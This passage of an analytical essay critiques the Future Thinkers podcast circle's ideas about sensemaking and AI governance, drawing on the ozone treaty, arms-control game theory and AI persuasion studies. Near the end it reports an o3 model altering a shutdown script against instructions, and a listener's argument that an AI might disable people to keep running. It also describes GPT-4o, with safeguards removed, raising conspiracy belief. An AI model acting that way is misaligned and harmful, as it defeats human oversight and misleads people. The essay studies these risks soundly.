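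The hosts could have tested the course fairly easily by putting half the applicants on a waiting list, asking everyone to predict a few dozen public events before and after the ten weeks, and comparing the scores. They report no such results. Their description of the problem also makes failure hard to recognise. According to Future Thinkers, many successful people don't realise that they lack sovereignty, and those who gain it must practise daily to keep it. A student who notices no benefit can conclude that he hasn't practised enough. He may also find it hard to get his money back, because the refund period ends 30 days after purchase, less than halfway through the course.

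### What the show sold

Besides the courses, the hosts sold memberships, and by episode 119 listeners had to pay at least five dollars a month to hear full episodes. They also promoted Qualia, a supplement sold as a "smart drug" by Neurohacker Collective, which Schmachtenberger had co-founded and to which Greenhall also belonged. On the page for the 2017 interview, Future Thinkers offered listeners ten per cent off Qualia and said the hosts had tried it. Qualia later sponsored several episodes, including both parts of an interview with Greenhall.

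The hosts disclosed all this, and nothing in the transcripts suggests that it changed what anyone said. But Schmachtenberger himself complained that money can distort the picture in research on patentable drugs without anyone lying. Neither host asked how this argument applied to him, given that he had a supplement to sell. Wheal also told Future Thinkers that commercialisation was one of the main dangers in using powerful tools for personal transformation, along with turning them into weapons or mere pleasures.

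### "Sensemaking Cubed"

The circle's best-known critics are probably the anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh and the psychologist Matthew Browne, who host the podcast Decoding the Gurus. *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* (Kavanagh and Browne, 2022) analyses Rebel Wisdom's *Making Sense of Sensemaking*, a film in which the three men discuss the subject for two hours and forty minutes. Kavanagh and Browne called their episode "Sensemaking Cubed" because it was sensemaking about sensemaking about sensemaking. Their main complaint was vagueness. Hall said that no one can simply be told what sensemaking is, and they compared defining it to stapling a jellyfish to a wall.

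Wheal came on their podcast three months later to reply. In Decoding the Gurus' *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022), the three men briefly discussed the film and then how people had made sense of Covid on social media and in universities. Kavanagh and Browne admitted that their coverage had been "relatively scathing" and praised Wheal for taking it well. They found some common ground with him but still saw the world differently. They were still critical of the wider circle in *A Sense-Making Odyssey, Part 2* (Kavanagh and Browne, 2025), where they made fun of Hall for explaining that even silence can be a form of sensemaking.

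The charge of vagueness is fairer to Hall than to Ivanova, who defined sovereignty plainly in one sentence. Kavanagh later made an argument that applies better to Future Thinkers, although his example was Jordan Peterson's online academy. He told Greenberg (2026), in *The seductiveness of secular gurus*, that long hours of podcasts can give people an "illusion of expertise". He thought students learn most from the dull parts of a degree, such as working through data and repeatedly getting things wrong. The hosts' compulsory exercises make their students work, but a student writing about his own purpose in life has nothing to check his answers against. He can therefore finish all ten lessons without learning that he was wrong about anything.

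### Half of all medical papers

In episode 64, Gilliland recommended asking "What is true? What is real?" about everything. But when he heard Schmachtenberger claim that half the articles in leading medical journals prove wrong within five years, he said "That's unbelievable", Ivanova said "Yeah", and Schmachtenberger went on.

Two well-known studies give some idea of the real figure. In *JAMA* in 2005, John Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects than another seven had reported. It confirmed 20, and the other 11 remained largely unchallenged. Just under a third of these unusually famous papers had therefore proved wrong or exaggerated.

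In 2013, Vinay Prasad and colleagues found a figure closer to half when they examined ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 363 articles that tested an established medical practice, about 40 per cent found that the practice did not work or was worse than an alternative, and 38 per cent supported it. But the study counted failed practices, which the articles themselves exposed, so it is poor evidence that medical journals are usually wrong.

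Neither study measured how many papers fail within five years, so they cannot confirm or refute Schmachtenberger's exact figure. They support his broader point that doctors should be wary of a single striking result, but not his comparison with tea leaves, since among Ioannidis's 45 studies, later research had confirmed nearly three for every one it contradicted.

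## Whether better collective judgement must come before governing AI

Schmachtenberger's figure for medical journals was a small part of a larger argument about technology, which he set out in the same 2017 interview with Future Thinkers. He went through asteroids, solar flares, nuclear war, ecological collapse and AI, and said that the loss of sensemaking lay beneath the dangers people create for themselves. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

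1. Exponential technology, including AI, keeps multiplying the effects of people's choices.
2. It does not make the choices any better.
3. Good choices depend on sensemaking, which needs coherent information.
4. That information is becoming less coherent as rivals deceive one another on a larger scale.
5. People therefore make worse choices with larger effects, and a civilisation that goes on like this destroys itself.

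Ivanova said this was something "a lot of people aren't talking about", and she picked out the idea that the loss could itself accelerate.

If technology doubles the damage a bad decision can do, people have to make half as many bad decisions to keep the total damage the same. After five doublings, they can make only one thirty-second as many. This can end badly even if judgement improves, as long as it improves more slowly than power grows, so Schmachtenberger could drop his claim that information is becoming less coherent and keep most of the argument.

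He gave little evidence for that claim. He thought society was close to "peak discoherence", after which it might never recover a shared understanding, but he didn't say how to measure this. In climate science, understanding has improved, but emissions have kept rising. For decades, scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees.

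Technology can also improve choices. Later in the interview, Schmachtenberger himself hoped that networks of sensors would report on air, water, soil and fisheries in real time, and that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would combine the data. Some of this now exists. Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used deep learning on satellite images and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems.

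Schmachtenberger still expected power to grow faster than wisdom. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7 — Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he explains why by comparing humans with lions. A slightly faster lion eats the slower gazelles and leaves the faster ones to breed, so predator and prey improve together. People improve their tools by thinking, which is much quicker than breeding. A trawler can get a mile-long net within a few years, too quickly for the fish to adapt.

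### Grey goo

Schmachtenberger described a tree that feeds pollinators, holds the soil in place and produces oxygen, until someone cuts it down and sells it as $10,000 worth of timber. Ivanova said this sounded like "a grey goo scenario". The engineer Eric Drexler used "grey goo" for tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything else. In Ivanova's version, people reduce complicated things to a uniform goo of monetary value.

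Her image shows how people can lose information without anyone lying. The timber merchant knows the price exactly and doesn't need to know anything about the soil. Gilliland asked whether separate digital tokens for oxygen and the tree's other benefits would help. Schmachtenberger doubted it, because people would compete to collect the tokens as they now compete for money. But negotiators have sometimes found it useful to reduce different things to one number.

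### The bridge and the owls

In episodes 57 to 59, Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that democracy also made decisions with too little information. Suppose a proposed bridge would shorten the drive to work but kill the local owls and damage some fisheries. A vote offers only yes or no, so either the owls or the commuters lose, and each side organises against the other. Schmachtenberger thought this "will always drive polarization", and that polarisation eventually leads to radicalisation and war.

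He wanted people to list everything the bridge would affect before anyone proposed a design. They might then build the bridge slightly further along, where there are no owls, or use pontoon boats. They might find that nearly all the traffic goes to one company, which could move its headquarters. He compared this to having two eyes, whose slightly different views together give depth perception. He did not want a dictatorship, and he thought democracy was better than the systems that came before it.

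This is good advice about building bridges, but many democracies already follow some of it. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to study alternatives before they approve a project likely to do serious environmental damage. The studies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. Sometimes the only good place for the bridge is where the owls live, and people have to choose between the two even when they understand the problem well.

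Some evidence suggests that AI can help with the kind of search Schmachtenberger wanted. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had people in Britain write their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, they only had to agree on a statement, and the outcome didn't put anyone's job or any forest at risk.

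Schmachtenberger also thought that large groups were bound to decide badly. Citing the physicist Geoffrey West, he said that companies and countries gain less and less from each extra member, until people do better by working against the group. But size alone doesn't make people less capable together. West and his colleagues found that larger cities tend to produce more per person than smaller ones, for example in wages and patents.

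### A treaty before the science was settled

One could draw from all this the strong conclusion that governing AI has to wait until people understand the world much better, or the weak one that better understanding makes governance work better.

Schmachtenberger came close to the strong claim when he said that without better sensemaking every scenario fails. He hoped to redesign economics, sensemaking and government together rather than have people wait, but he had little faith in ordinary reform. When Rutt suggested taking money out of politics and making polluters pay for the damage they do, Schmachtenberger told The Jim Rutt Show that this could not work even in principle, because powerful economic interests would corrupt the laws meant to restrain them. Ivanova endorsed his diagnosis, but that doesn't commit her to the view that rules for AI should wait.

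The Montreal Protocol is a good test of the strong claim. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others blamed air movements or the solar cycle.

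In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were flying into the hole that month, and about two weeks after the signing the project's scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was to blame. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the delegates had set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it.

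The protocol worked partly because its negotiators expected to learn more. It required a review of the science at least every four years, and by 1992 governments had replaced the cut of one half with a ban in rich countries from 1996. The protocol also gave each gas a score for how much ozone it could destroy. This was the sort of single number that worried Ivanova, but it made agreement easier by letting each country decide which CFCs to cut first, as long as the total fell.

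So governments don't have to wait for settled science. Schmachtenberger could fairly reply that the basic chemistry was already sound and scientists could measure the gases in the air. Governments also had an easier problem than AI. A few large companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas a company that gives up building a powerful AI may have nothing comparable to sell. The protocol refutes the strong claim as a general rule, but it doesn't show that a treaty on AI would succeed.

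### When everyone sees the danger

Schmachtenberger's own example of an arms race is an even bigger problem for the strong claim. He told Future Thinkers that nobody, however rich or powerful, wants to live in a world of armed drones that recognise faces. Countries build them anyway. If they signed a treaty, each would expect the others to break it secretly, so each would break it too, while spying on its rivals and misleading their spies.

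To see how this multipolar trap works, suppose two countries would each score 3 if neither built the drones and 1 if both did. A country that built them alone would score 4 and leave the other with 0. Each country does better by building, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't build and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. So both build and each scores 1, though each would have scored 3 if neither had built.

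Both countries can know all of this and still be stuck, so they need a way to catch cheats. Suppose that when inspectors catch a country building drones, the other builds them too and both score 1. If the chance of catching a cheat is *p*, a country that cheats on an honest partner can expect to score 4 − 3*p*. When *p* is above one third, this is less than the 3 it gets for keeping its word, so inspectors could miss more than half of all cheating and the treaty might still hold.

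Cold War arms control offers a comparison. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The two governments still distrusted each other, but inspections let them check whether the other was keeping the agreement.

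If inspection counts as sensemaking because it tells a country what its rivals are doing, the claim becomes much narrower. Governments would need reliable information about a few specific activities, and could get it without first repairing the news media or public debate. AI will be harder to inspect than missiles. Training a large model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide, but a finished model can be copied onto a few drives, and a drone that recognises faces looks much like one that doesn't.

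Ivanova asked how a new civilisation that isn't designed to win wars would survive those that are. She had been reading Carl Jung on a Native American people who seemed serene and at one with their surroundings but were very vulnerable to invasion.

Schmachtenberger answered that it should develop "strength", the ability to avoid defeat, and give up "power", the ability to defeat others. Rivals copy any new weapon, but he thought they couldn't turn better cooperation against anyone. A society whose members shared everything they knew would invent better medicines and machines than its rivals, and other countries would copy its way of life to get the same results. This conflicts with his own account of history, in which people have used cooperation against each other for thousands of years. In the 2017 interview he told Future Thinkers that early tribes had to cooperate closely to fight other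 tribes, and that kingdoms and nations grew as teams joined forces against bigger teams.

### Acting on limited evidence

The weak claim is much better supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may commit themselves to rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence, and better evidence would reduce both risks.

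It is also getting harder to produce. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Public models now manage up to 27 hours on some newer and harder tasks, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double fifteen times in the roughly four and a half years that an average American environmental study takes.

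This supports Schmachtenberger's worry that technology can advance faster than people understand it, but it also makes waiting for that understanding more dangerous. A more practical course is to pass rules that produce information, such as requirements to report accidents or let outsiders test a model, and to set dates for revising those rules. Better judgement could then come partly from governing, as it did when the ozone treaty required governments to keep reviewing the science.

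### Can AI improve people's judgement?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Future Thinkers that AIs "will make us better humans". Experiments suggest that whether an AI improves people's beliefs depends heavily on what someone tells it to do.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

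In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People responded to what looked like good evidence and often couldn't tell when it was wrong.

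The same model can strengthen or weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The ordinary version gave similar results. Participants also rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. However, a later conversation that corrected the claims reversed the increase in belief, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

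These results fit Schmachtenberger's argument about incentives better than his argument about technology in general. A company could make its chatbot considerably more truthful with a short instruction. But if customers prefer a chatbot that encourages their suspicions, a company competing for them has a reason not to add that instruction. A rule requiring accuracy could help, and governments could pass one without waiting for the public to become wiser.

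### What they thought of AI itself

Ivanova herself has said fairly little about AI, and most episodes in Future Thinkers' *Artificial Intelligence* archive are interviews with guests. In the first episode, Gilliland and Ivanova asked whether a superintelligence would behave more like the Terminator or the Buddha. They suggested that an AI might lack human ego, desires and fears, and that meditation might show people how it thinks. Future Thinkers' short video *What if Artificial Intelligence was enlightened?* goes further and raises the possibility that consciousness without a human body, and the violence and addiction that come with one, might simply be enlightenment. In the notes for episode 2, Ivanova wrote that she and Gilliland had discussed whether people would merge with AI, and that creativity was possibly the most important thing in human life.

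In a comment under the first episode, a listener called Frank pointed out a problem with the Buddha example, which is that an AI needs no fear of death to resist being switched off. If its goal is to gain knowledge, it can learn more if it keeps running, and it might disable people who could stop it. Later tests gave his point some support. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes altered a shutdown script to keep solving maths problems, even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

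By July 2019, both hosts were more concerned with improving people. In *The FutureThinkers* (2019), an episode of Singularity University's podcast The Feedback Loop, they talked about humanity's relationship with technology and the need to upgrade humans through sovereignty and shadow work, according to Future Thinkers. This is close to Schmachtenberger's view that people need better judgement to match their growing power.

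Schmachtenberger later applied that view to AI at length in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a 2023 conversation on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification. He argued that AI speeds up everything the present economy does, including the damage. He thought intelligence is good at reaching narrow goals, and that it takes wisdom to hold back when reaching them would harm something else. By then he had moved some way from his earlier hopes for sensors and deep learning and put more weight on restraint.

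Hall has gone in a more religious direction. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, he would have AI governed by the commons, meaning what people hold and look after together, rather than by the market or the state, the usual options. He thinks a commons depends on a church, by which he means the shared practices that turn a collection of people into a community with a soul. In this broad sense, ancient Athens had a church in its worship of Athena.

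Hall also thinks nobody can align AI with "humanity", because he sees humanity as an abstraction without a soul. He thinks one could align it with a person or perhaps a community, so he favours personal AIs over a few central ones. Rutt objected that if a soul is whatever organises a living thing, as Aristotle thought, then a society might have one too. Hall replied that a society is what remains when a community has lost its soul.

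Even without the theology, personal AIs would not remove the multipolar trap. If ten competing editors each had a perfectly loyal AI, each AI might well advise its owner to run the alarming headline. Hall could say that the editors need to become a community first. That would again require people to change before any rules are made, and a community in one country has little influence over an AI company in another.
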